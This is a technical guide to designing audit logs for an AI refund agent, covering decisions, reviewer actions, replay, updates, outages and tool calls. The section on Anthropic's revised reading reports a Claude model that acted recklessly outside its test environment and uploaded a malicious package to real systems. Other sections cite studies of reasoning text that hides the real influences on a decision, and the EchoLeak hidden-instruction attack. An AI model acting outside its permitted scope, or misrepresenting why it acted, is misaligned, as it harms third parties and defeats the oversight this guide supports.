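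A reasonable compromise is to keep entries for all consequential events for the full 183 days, but delete the model-call content after 30 days unless the case involved an error, a complaint or an employee's override. At any time, the shop would hold about 88 GB of entries and 54 GB of recent content, plus the content of the flagged cases. This is roughly a third of the full volume, and the shop could still answer unanticipated questions for a month after each event. But a problem discovered in the third month may involve unflagged cases, whose content would already be deleted. If the system were high-risk, the six-month minimum could also apply to any model-call content that forms part of the required logs.

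The shop will have to revise its list as it learns. CEN includes a section on continually reassessing which events to log, and AESIA advises companies to repeat the selection process at intervals that depend on how often the system, its context or its risks change. If an investigation stalls because the log lacks the necessary information, that is a good reason to add a row to the list. The shop should also record the date of every change to its logging rules. Otherwise, if it starts logging the use of stored exchange rates in March, someone who finds no such entries for February might conclude that the agent never used a stored rate that month.

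## Recording decisions

For logging purposes, a decision is any output of an AI system that a person or another program acts on. For example, when the refund agent approves €40 for a coat, the payment system sends the money. Refusing a refund and escalating a case to an employee are also decisions. So is choosing not to act, because the customer has to wait while the request stays open. A draft reply that the harness discards is not a decision, since no person or program acts on it.

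Choices not to act are the easiest to leave out of a log because they often produce no tool call and no message. The shop can record them by having the harness close every run with one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as pay, refuse, escalate or wait. The set also needs a separate outcome for runs in which the model gave no usable answer. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs in which language models handled invented financial cases. Whenever the test software found no permitted decision in a model's output, it filled in a default, "investigate" for one task and "quarantine" for the other. The logs did not mark these defaults, so nobody can distinguish them from decisions the models made.

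### What a decision entry contains

The title of *Log Production Predictions with the Model's Version and Input Data*, a practice in SE-ML's engineering catalogue, lists the core contents of a log entry. The practice describes tracing decisions without the input data as "almost inconceivable". The appliedAI Institute's *Inference Log* adds the output and other metadata so that a reader can reconstruct how the system reached its decision. The log of an agent that moves money needs a few more fields.

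Suppose a customer bought the €60 coat on 2 March and the warehouse registered its return on 8 April. The shop deducts €20 from anything that comes back after 30 days, and an employee checks every deduction. A complete entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the coat | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Time and source | 10:30:41, harness | Places the decision in order and shows which component reported it |
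| Trace identifier | R-58213 | Leads to the lookups and the payment for the same case |
| Full assembled input | Link to the stored text, with its hash | Shows exactly what the model received |
| Model and prompt version | Model build 4.1.3, system prompt 17 | Identifies the system that decided |
| Sampling settings | Temperature: 0 configured, none sent | Shows how much randomness the shop allowed |
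| Output | Link to the model's exact text; harness read it as "refund €40" | Separates what the model wrote from how the software interpreted it |
| Rule and facts | Late-return rule, version 6; 37 days | Gives the customer a reason that someone can check |
| Confidence | None supplied | Shows that the field is empty on purpose |
| Human review | Employee 114 saw the amount, the rule and a one-line summary; opened 10:31:02, accepted 10:31:08 | Shows what the check consisted of |
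| Action taken | €40 payment requested 10:31:09; reply "accepted" | Connects the decision to its effect |

The stored input has to be the exact text the harness sent, because a template and a list of values would not show whether the harness cut something off. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and it changes if the text changes. An auditor can use it to check that nobody has altered the stored copy, but, as Khatchadourian points out, someone who no longer has the content cannot use the hash to explain a change.

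Sampling settings control how a model picks each next token, a word or part of a word. The best known is temperature; at zero, the model always picks the most probable token. The model may not use the configured value. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, and *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, omitted the setting from requests to some reasoning models because they do not accept zero. In Khatchadourian's data, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had not included one. An entry should therefore record both the configured setting and the one sent, if any.

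The rule field is more trustworthy when ordinary code applies the rule. Code that counts 37 days and subtracts €20 can log exactly what it did. If the model applies the rule itself, the field holds only the rule the model named. In many companies, the model's output and the result of the rule check end up in different logs. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this the "Fragmented Trace Problem" and proposes a common record format that joins the two.

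A log entry should include a confidence score when a component calculates one, as a fraud detector might. A percentage that a language model writes about its own answer is less reliable. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites a test on prediction-market questions in which every model was overconfident. The shop can still log such a figure, labelled as written by the language model, and later compare it with how often the model was right.

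Entries this complete are rare, at least in research. Ren and colleagues looked for five elements: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from each order to the intent behind it, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. The most complete of the studies they classified recorded three. Reasoning text was among the most commonly recorded items, and human intervention was among the rarest. The survey's coding is provisional and covers experiments rather than banks' own systems.

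### The reviewer's part in the decision

Suppose the customer had told the shop in a message that they posted the coat on 30 March, 28 days after buying it, and that the courier was slow. The message was in the model's input but not on the reviewer's screen. An entry containing only "approved by employee 114" would suggest that a person had considered the deduction and found it fair. The fuller entry would show that the employee spent six seconds on a summary that omitted the posting date, the only fact in dispute.

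A record of human review should therefore include what the reviewer saw, when they opened the case and when they decided. It should also show whether they accepted, edited or overrode the proposal, with the values before and after any edit and the reason for it. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, adds that the evidence should show whether meaningful intervention was possible in that situation. In the shop, this means recording whether the payment was still waiting when the employee looked at it, because approval after the money had gone out would be a formality.

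A single review time is weak evidence of how carefully an employee checked a decision, since six seconds may be enough for a simple case and twenty minutes may include a break. Review times are more informative in aggregate. If employees accept 99.8% of deductions in under ten seconds, the agent is in practice making the decision.

Even identifying the reviewer can be difficult. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a logging platform partly to meet Article 12 of the EU AI Act. The platform recorded which customer organisation had used the system, but not which person. Recording the person would have meant changing the login system as well as the log, and might have conflicted with data privacy.

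*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks, logging inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors is not enough to comply with Article 12. According to the paper, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective review, which a log can miss even if it records every model output correctly. The paper proposes a minimum record of six items, which the right-hand column applies to the shop.

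| Item | What the shop could record |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | When the case passed from the agent to an employee, and back |
| Declared versus observed role | The agent is supposed to propose deductions; how often employees change them |
| Oversight checkpoints | Where a person could intervene, and what they did there |
| Repair episodes | The customer's objection and how the shop corrected the refund |
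| Grounding signals | Which policy text and order data the decision rested on |
| Final decision ownership | The employee or team that answers for the €40 |

One of the paper's examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024 after its website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A log of the question and answer would have shown the mistake, but not necessarily whether the chatbot had drawn on the airline's policy or who at the airline was responsible for checking its answers.

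The practical case for these items is stronger than the legal one. Article 12 explicitly requires the identity of human reviewers only for remote biometric identification. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) relies more on Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. It argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without being useful evidence that anyone could have exercised oversight. The six-item record is also untested in real use, since the paper's other illustration is an invented hiring process. Not all six items are simple fields. The shop can log a handover when it happens, but it can compare the agent's declared and observed roles only by analysing many entries together.

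### Whether reasoning text explains a decision

A model's reasoning text is not necessarily the reason for its decision, and a deployer may not have the text at all. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its developer documentation, explains that the company's programming interface never returns Claude's raw reasoning. A deployer can get at most a summary written by a different model, and the newest models return an empty field unless the deployer asks for the summary. The shop's log should label such text as a summary, because it may omit details from the original reasoning.

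Even the raw reasoning text could still be incomplete. Researchers test for this by planting something in the input and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues (2025) found lower rates with a similar design, which Young cites as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

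The exact percentages depend on who or what classifies the cases. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so a log that kept only the answers would lose most of the acknowledgements.

A similar gap appears in tasks closer to real decisions than exam questions with planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models screen job applicants, approve loans and admit students. They created two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, then looked for attributes that shifted decisions but that the models rarely cited as a justification in their reasoning. On the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage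 points more often, with identical finances. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses cited religion. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Someone reading either decision alone would have found a sensible financial explanation and no reason to look further. The effects detected in the study are small, and for a third of them the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

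Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since any short text has to leave out much of what happens inside a model. When they allowed the models more computation, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. This is a fair defence of the models, but it helps an investigator less, because the log lacks the omitted factor in either case.

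In 2025, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had used it. This suggests that the refund agent's reasoning text will probably show a currency conversion in several steps, but might not show a slight tendency to be generous to polite customers.

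### Anthropic's revised reading

In July 2026, Anthropic drew a conclusion from reasoning text, and in September it withdrew that conclusion. During security tests, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online by mistake. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

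Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) stated that Claude "believed" the repository was part of the simulation. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a model alignment failure. It based this reading on the reasoning text, in which Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made firm statements about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had since checked the text against other evidence. In the first check, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time and without context. They judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so in its reasoning in three cases, about 1% of all actions.

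Anthropic also edited the evidence the model saw and reran it from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the stated belief had been driving the behaviour, the second share should have changed too. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload plan in every rerun, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of them.

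Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. It did not find that the model was knowingly dishonest, and it warns that edited transcripts cannot fully reproduce the original situation. It still trusts reasoning text and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The reasoning text in a log can therefore indicate what a model may have been responding to, but confirming it takes evidence from outside the model's own account.

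Reasoning text is direct evidence of what the model wrote before it acted. If the text for the coat reads "returned after 73 days" and the input gives 37, the investigator has found a likely error and can check it. But if the text does not mention the customer's tone, the investigator has learned very little about whether tone mattered. Ren and colleagues call a stated belief or motive "a claim to test, not a record". The shop should keep the text in its own field and never copy the model's explanation into the field for the rule applied.

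### Whether a decision can be replayed

Running a case again is the natural way to test an explanation, but the same input may not reproduce the original output, even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of one request about the physicist Richard Feynman, on the same model at this setting, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

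The cause is rounding. Computers store very large and very small numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token then builds on a different text. The result can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server, which the shop cannot record in its log.

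*MarginGate* (2026) measured this effect in five open models and found that changing the batch size altered 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. Even these small rates add up over a whole answer. If each token has a 0.5% chance of changing, about 63% of 200-token answers will differ somewhere. Most differences will be harmless changes of wording, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that earlier studies found differences in the extracted answers as well as in the raw text.

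Caching is a further source of variation in agents. An agent sends its whole transcript back to the model at every step, so servers save time by storing, or caching, intermediate calculations for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of the cache on 80 tasks with several steps and tool calls, sending one request at a time so that batching could not affect the results. With the cache off, every repeated run matched to the last token. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, runs that used the cache differed from runs that recalculated everything in 37.4% of tasks. The figure rose to 82.5% for a compressed version of the model. On a separate set of maths problems, average accuracy did not detectably change, but some answers switched from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state, each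 kind of run repeated exactly. A log of requests would not record that state, because it is not part of the request.

An agent can also reach the same decision in different ways, which a record of the decision alone would not show. In Khatchadourian's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times for 84% of the problems, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%. For one record with a negative price, it chose to quarantine the data every time but called the tool for alerting a person in only one of the three runs. The runs used the provider's default randomness, so they show how an agent might behave in ordinary use rather than at a temperature of zero.

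### What to store for a reliable replay

Exact replay is possible if the software does not ask the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores every response from the model and the tools, each with a hash of the request that produced it. During replay, the ordinary code runs again, and whenever it makes a request with a matching hash, the system returns the stored response. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for this kind of replay:

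- The task, starting state, code and configuration stay the same.
- The ordinary software always does the same thing when given the same state and inputs.
- The log contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
- The replay checks that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the stored result.

This would let the shop step through the coat case and find, for example, that the harness passed the customer's message to the model but left it off the reviewer's screen. But it can only replay what the log captured. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) considers separately whether a record preserves the actions that actually ran. Logs can lose information. In Khatchadourian's experiment, the software rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions varied and left the tool results blank, although those are the cases where a reader would most want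 them.

Stored responses cannot show what the model would have done with different facts, so the shop needs to decide which kind of replay it wants.

| Aim | What to store | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step through the original run | All model responses, tool results and outside inputs, in order | An exact reconstruction of the recorded run |
| Make the model write the same text again | The full input and settings, the model itself, the software and hardware versions, and the state of the cache | Identical text, if batch size cannot affect the calculation |
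| Test whether a fact changed the decision | The full input, model and prompt versions, settings and tool results | A difference in rates over many reruns |

A shop can usually expect to get identical text only on machines it controls. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the time to process 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. A shop that rents a model through a provider's interface cannot make this change itself, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time a dispute arises.

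Testing a fact is more often feasible, and more useful in a dispute. The shop could use the stored tool results to run the coat case 100 times with a return date of 8 April and 100 times with 30 March. It would need a rule for cases where the changed date leads the agent to make a lookup that has no stored result. If the agent deducts €20 in 96 of the first 100 runs and 3 of the second, the date almost certainly caused the deduction, whatever reason appears in the reasoning text. If it deducts €20 in only 60 of the first 100, the customer's refund depended partly on chance.

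A few reruns could easily fail to reveal this inconsistency. Khatchadourian calculates that if a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all match 73% of the time, and eight runs will all match 43% of the time.

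## Recording updates, disruptions and external values

Rerunning the coat case with a different return date is a fair test only if the rest of the system matches its state at the original decision. So the shop has to know which model, prompt and settings were live at the time, whether the services the agent depended on were working, and what outside information it received. A decision entry records some of this, such as the model version, but not when that version went live, who approved it or what else changed the same night.

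### What counts as an update

An update is any change that could make the agent treat the same case differently. Ojewale and colleagues recommend treating prompts, retrieval indexes (the searchable stores from which a system fetches documents), tool definitions and safety policies as versioned assets, with a person and a time attached to every change. For the refund agent, the list might look like this:

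| Part | A change that could alter a refund |
|---|---|
| Model | A new build interprets "unworn" more strictly |
| System prompt | A new line asks for shorter replies, and the agent stops asking when the customer posted the goods |
| Settings | The default amount of reasoning drops |
| Harness | Code that shortens long conversations cuts the customer's first message |
| Tools | The order lookup returns the delivery date in place of the purchase date |
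| Retrieval index | A rebuilt index ranks last year's refund policy above the current one |
| Safety filter | A stricter filter blocks messages that mention a medical reason for the return |
| Serving | The model's provider moves requests to different servers |

Ojewale and colleagues want the log to contain enough detail to identify when a change in configuration could plausibly explain a change in outcomes, which does not require recording every low-level setting.

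For the model that went live at 02:00, a full entry might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changed | Model build 4.1.2 to 4.1.3 |
| Unchanged | System prompt 17, tool definitions 9, retrieval index 31, safety filter 5 |
| Reason | The old build sometimes misread dates |
| Time | Planned 02:00:00; first server switched 02:00:08, last server 02:03:51 |
| Approver | Head of customer service, 16:20 the day before |
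| Tests | 400 past refunds, test set 12: same decision in 391; an employee accepted the other nine. No foreign-currency cases |
| Share of traffic | 100% from 02:03:51 |
| Rollback | Build 4.1.2 available for seven days; the duty engineer may restore it |

Both builds were handling refunds for almost four minutes, so the time of a refund in that window does not show which build decided it. If the shop had started by sending the new build 10% of cases, the overlap could have lasted for days. Each decision entry therefore needs to include the build's version number, even when the log lists every update. Restoring the old build would count as another update and need its own entry.

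The entry should name the tests, because "tests passed" alone would not show that they included no foreign-currency cases. It also needs an unambiguous time. ISO/IEC's draft recommends a standard timestamp format and a way of determining the time zone if the timestamp omits it.

A record of approvals will miss unauthorised changes. xAI traced Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025 to an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt. VentureBeat reproduces xAI's statement, which dates the change to about 3:15 a.m. "PST" on 14 May. California was on daylight time that day, so taking "PST" literally would put the time off by an hour. Newsday (2025) reports that an employee made the change. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI acknowledged that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes.

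The shop can guard against this by having the harness hash the instructions it actually sends and write an entry whenever the hash changes. A change at 3:15 in the morning would then leave a record even if nobody had filled in a form. If the new hash matches no approved version, the software can raise an alarm.

### Hosted models that change under the same name

A shop that rents its model may not know when the model has been updated. OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" points to the latest version available to ChatGPT's paying subscribers. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to the model behind this name on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. A log that recorded only the name "chat-latest" would show none of these changes. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

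Google Cloud offers aliases that automatically move to the newest stable version of a model. In its list, the alias "gemini-2.0-flash" points to a version with a different name, "gemini-2.0-flash-001", but "gemini-2.5-pro" is the name of both the alias and the version. If the log recorded "gemini-2.5-pro", an investigator could not tell whether the shop had requested a fixed version or the newest one.

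In a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, for example, a user reported that the model's results had become less consistent. The user was sending it batches of 33 one-second audio clips to categorise and score, and had kept the same settings since 15 April, with the temperature at zero. The post is not evidence that Google changed anything. The user's records ruled out a change of settings, but the user could not tell from them whether the cause was a new model, a fault on Google's servers or a difference in the audio.

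The shop can reduce this uncertainty by requesting a fixed version where the provider offers one. It should log the name it requested and any more exact version label returned with the reply. It can also run the same 50 past refund cases every night and log the results. Since a model's answers vary even without an update, a fall from 48 correct decisions to 47 would mean little, but a fall to 38 that lasted three nights would be a good reason to contact the provider. The log would show roughly when the change began.

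### Tracing a change in behaviour to its cause

Even a fixed version can behave differently if the provider changes how it runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults from August and September 2025. The longest-running began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers unintentionally caused more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

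Meanwhile, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a bug in a compiler (a program that translates code for the chips) sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. It wrote that it "lacked a clear way to connect these to each of our recent changes". Its evaluations had also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, so it is still unclear whether that model was affected, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

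Customers' exposure varied by service. On Amazon Bedrock, which also offers Claude, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. A customer that had logged only the model's name could not have used these figures to estimate its own risk, so the log entry for a model call should also name the service that supplied the model.

A second set of problems arose in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces complaints about its programming agent to three separate changes. The right-hand column lists the record that could have exposed each change.

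| Change | In effect | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The effort value sent with each request |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The full input of each model call |
| New system-prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | The prompt's version and hash |

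From 26 March to 7 April, some users could have been affected by both the lower effort and the bug, while others were affected by only one or neither. The combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic's staff and tests could not reproduce it. Two unrelated experiments, one run only inside the company, made the bug harder to find. A log of updates should therefore record which groups of users, including the company's own staff, received each change.

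Most users kept the new default, so a log of only the settings they chose themselves would have shown no change after 4 March.

When a user returned after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save money and time. Because of the deletion bug, it did so at every later turn, and the model kept working without the text that explained its earlier choices. Version numbers would not have been enough to find the bug, because the feature's description would have looked harmless in a list of updates. Someone comparing the full inputs of successive model calls could have seen that the reasoning was missing.

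Anthropic had tested the prompt line for several weeks without finding any loss of quality. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed that the prompt line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and it has built tools that make the changes easier to review and audit.

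xAI combined records and experiments in a similar way after Grok posted offensive material in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's finding that a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought back old instructions. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes its account of the tests that followed, which singled out three lines, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people. Because the old instructions came back through code, a history of the prompt file alone might not have shown them. The hash should cover the fixed instructions after the harness has put them together.

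### Disruptions

A disruption is a period in which part of the system fails or works worse than it should. The shop's entry for the exchange-rate outage could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start | Last good reply 09:13:52; first failed request 09:14:07 |
| Detection | 09:15:00, by the scheduled check |
| End | First good reply 11:40:12; agent back on live rates 11:41:00 |
| Affected functions | Refunds that need a currency conversion; all others normal |
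| Degraded mode | Agent uses stored exchange rates |

Degraded mode is how the system operates during a disruption. The agent could have held foreign-currency refunds until the service recovered, or passed them to employees. Each choice affects customers differently, so recording only "exchange-rate service down" is not enough. The log needs two end times, one for when the service recovered and one for when the agent stopped using stored rates, because the second may be later.

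A fault that produces poor answers instead of error messages can start long before anyone detects it. Anthropic's routing error began on 5 August 2025, but the company opened its investigation only in late August. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident record, marks the problem as resolved on 17 September. A customer who took the opening of the incident as the start of the problem would overlook several weeks of possibly affected answers. The initial log entry for a disruption should therefore give the time when someone first observed it. A later entry, linked to the original, can add the true start.

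A provider's status page usefully supplements the shop's own record but is a poor replacement for it. In *Elevated errors with GPT-6 conversations on paid ChatGPT plans* (2026), OpenAI announced at 10:50 on 23 November that it was investigating and at 10:58 that it had identified the cause, but neither announcement said when the errors began. OpenAI also warns that its availability figures are aggregates and that individual customers' experience may vary. The shop can identify which of its refunds an outage affected only from its own failed requests.

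### Heartbeats

If the log contains no refunds between 03:00 and 03:20, the agent may have had no customers or may have stopped working. A heartbeat is an entry that a component writes at regular intervals, even when it has nothing else to record, so that a reader can tell the difference. ISO/IEC's draft classifies periodic health checks, which work in the same way, as scheduled logging.

If the agent logged a heartbeat every minute, twenty entries between 03:00 and 03:20 would show that it was running. If the entries stopped after 03:07, something failed between then and 03:08. The interval determines how precisely the log shows when a failure began, so an hourly heartbeat would leave almost an hour of doubt.

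A crashed program cannot record its own crash, so a separate program, preferably on another machine, has to watch for the heartbeats and write an entry when one fails to arrive. A missing heartbeat may mean that the agent has crashed, the network has failed, or the log store has stopped accepting entries. Giving the harness, the payment connection and the log store separate heartbeats makes the fault easier to locate.

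A simple "still running" message can be misleading because the part of a program that sends heartbeats may keep working after the part that handles refunds has frozen. The heartbeat should include a measure of progress, such as the number of the last completed case and how many cases are waiting. The shop receives about 14 cases a minute on average. If the last completed case stays the same while the queue grows from 14 to 28 to 42, the agent is running but no longer processing refunds.

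Heartbeats take up little space. One heartbeat a minute adds 1,440 entries a day for each component, compared with 240,000 from the refund cases.

### The exchange-rate entry

An external value can be wrong even when every component appears to work. Suppose a customer returns goods priced at £100, and the shop pays the refund in euros. The live rate is 1.15 euros to the pound, so the customer is due €115. At 10:12, during the outage, the agent uses a stored rate of 1.20 and pays €120. The shop allows the agent to use rates up to one hour old, but this one is 21 hours old.

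| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Exchange-rate service, through the shop's stored copy |
| Value and unit | 1.20 euros per pound |
| Time observed | 13:12 the day before |
| Time used | 10:12 |
| Version | Rate table 8841 |
| Permitted age | One hour |
| Age check | 21 hours old; limit exceeded; refund continued |
| Fallback value | Yes, because the service did not reply |
| Result | £100 converted to €120 |

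ISO/IEC's draft includes the "acquisition and utilization of stored or external data" among the sources of information to log. Acquisition and use need separate times here because an entry with only the time of use would make a rate from the previous afternoon look like one from 10:12. The unit has to include the direction of the conversion, since someone who read 1.20 as pounds per euro would calculate a refund of €83.33.

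The entry should include the permitted age because the shop may change it. If the shop later raised the limit to 24 hours, a reviewer who compared old entries with the current setting would conclude that the 21-hour-old rate had been acceptable. The entry should also include the result of the age check because the repair depends on it. The shop has to add a check if the software never made one, or change what happens after a failed check if the software continued anyway.

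Many programs lose this information before they write to the log. A lookup function may return only the number 1.20, whether it came from the live service or from storage, so the code that calculates the refund cannot determine the source. The function should return the source, the time observed and a fallback marker with the number.

The entry does not contain the live rate of 1.15, because the agent could not obtain it during the outage. It therefore shows that the agent broke the one-hour rule, but not how much that cost. Once the service is back, the shop can look up the rate for 10:12 and add a linked entry recording the overpayment of €5.

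The same fields work for other external values. If an AI controller for a cold store relies on a thermometer, its log needs the sensor's identity, the unit, the time of the reading and a marker for any default temperature the controller used when the sensor failed. A spending limit that the refund agent reads from a shared settings file is also an external value, because someone outside the agent's team can change it.

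### Storing a copy or a pointer

The log can hold a copy of an external value or a pointer to where the value is stored. Pointers save space but can fail when the source changes.

Suppose the log in the £100 case has only a pointer to the shop's "stored pound-to-euro rate". When the service recovers at 11:40, the software overwrites that rate with 1.15. An investigator who follows the pointer in the afternoon finds the correct rate beside a refund of €120, and may conclude that the agent multiplied incorrectly, because the log has no record that the rate has changed since the refund.

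| What the log holds | What an investigator has after the source changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | The value the agent used | Takes more space and can duplicate private data |
| A pointer to the current value | The new value, with no sign of the change | Can support a false explanation |
| A pointer and a hash | Proof that the value changed | The original value is gone |
| A pointer to a fixed version, and a hash | The original, and a way to check it | Works only while someone keeps that version |

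A rate is only a few characters long, so the shop should always copy it. Pointers are often better for long documents and private material. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and edited summaries in the main record, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can open. For companies that cannot share their raw logs, they propose signed pointers, which let an outside auditor check, without seeing confidential content, that a record exists and is unaltered.

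A fixed version has to last at least as long as the log entries that point to it. If the shop keeps entries for 183 days but deletes old versions of its refund policy after 90, entries in the older half of the log will point to versions that no longer exist.

### Documents and web pages

Logs should record retrieved text more fully than a number, because text can change how the model behaves. In another 2025 post, Willison quotes xAI's explanation of a fault in its model Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". New web pages can therefore alter a model's answers without any update to the model, the prompt or the software. A record of the search results could explain such a change, but the list of updates would not.

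When the refund agent searches the shop's policies, the log should record the search query, the identity and version of each document found, and the exact passages that entered the model's input, in order. If the harness dropped passages to save space, the log should show which ones. An investigator can then tell whether the agent misread the current rule, received an outdated one, or never received a rule.

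When the model reads a web page, the shop should store the text as the model received it, because a link and a screenshot are not enough to show what it read. The page may change, or its owner may show different visitors different versions. A screenshot also would not reveal instructions in white text on a white background, which a model could read. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot used hidden instructions of this kind in an email. The shop should also label each passage with its source, so that an investigator can separate the shop's instructions from text that an outsider wrote. The label has to stay with the passage when an AI tool later searches the log, because the outsider's text can mislead that tool too.

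## Recording interactions with other IT systems

The refund agent pays customers through a payment system that keeps its own records and may belong to another company. The agent's log therefore has to show the call the model generated, the request the harness sent and the payment system's response.

Many agents have "skills", which are written instructions for reaching a goal. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out that the model still chooses its tools while following a skill, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls. A list of installed skills therefore can't replace a record of tool calls.

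### The tool-call entry

Suppose a customer sends back a pair of boots and the agent requests a refund of €80. The shop should record the following at each point:

| Point | What to record | Refund for the boots |
|---|---|---|
| Model's request | Tool, server, parameters and stated purpose | "Issue refund" on the payment server; 80.00 euros; "boots returned unworn" |
| Permission check | Rule, its version and the outcome | Refund limit of €500, version 4; allowed |
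| Authority and approval | Whom the agent acts for, and who approved the call | Customer-service department; no individual approval required |
| Credential | Its identifier, never the secret itself | Payment key 12 |
| Attempt | Time, attempt identifier, number of the try, exact request sent | 14:05:10; P-7731-2; try 1; 8,000 cents |
| Response | Time, status, reference, hash of the full reply | 14:05:12; accepted; payment 99120 |
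| Effect | What changed in the other system, and how the shop confirmed it | €80 booked; status lookup at 14:06:00 |
| Next model step | The exact text the model received | "Refund of €80 accepted" |

The parameters appear twice because the harness may change them. Here the model wrote 80.00 euros, but the payment system takes amounts in cents, so the harness sent 8,000. If the harness had skipped the conversion, the customer would have received 80 cents, and a log of only the model's request would not have shown the error.

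Readers should treat the stated purpose as cautiously as reasoning text. "Returned unworn" is the model's description, so the entry should also link to the customer's request and the warehouse's record of the boots.

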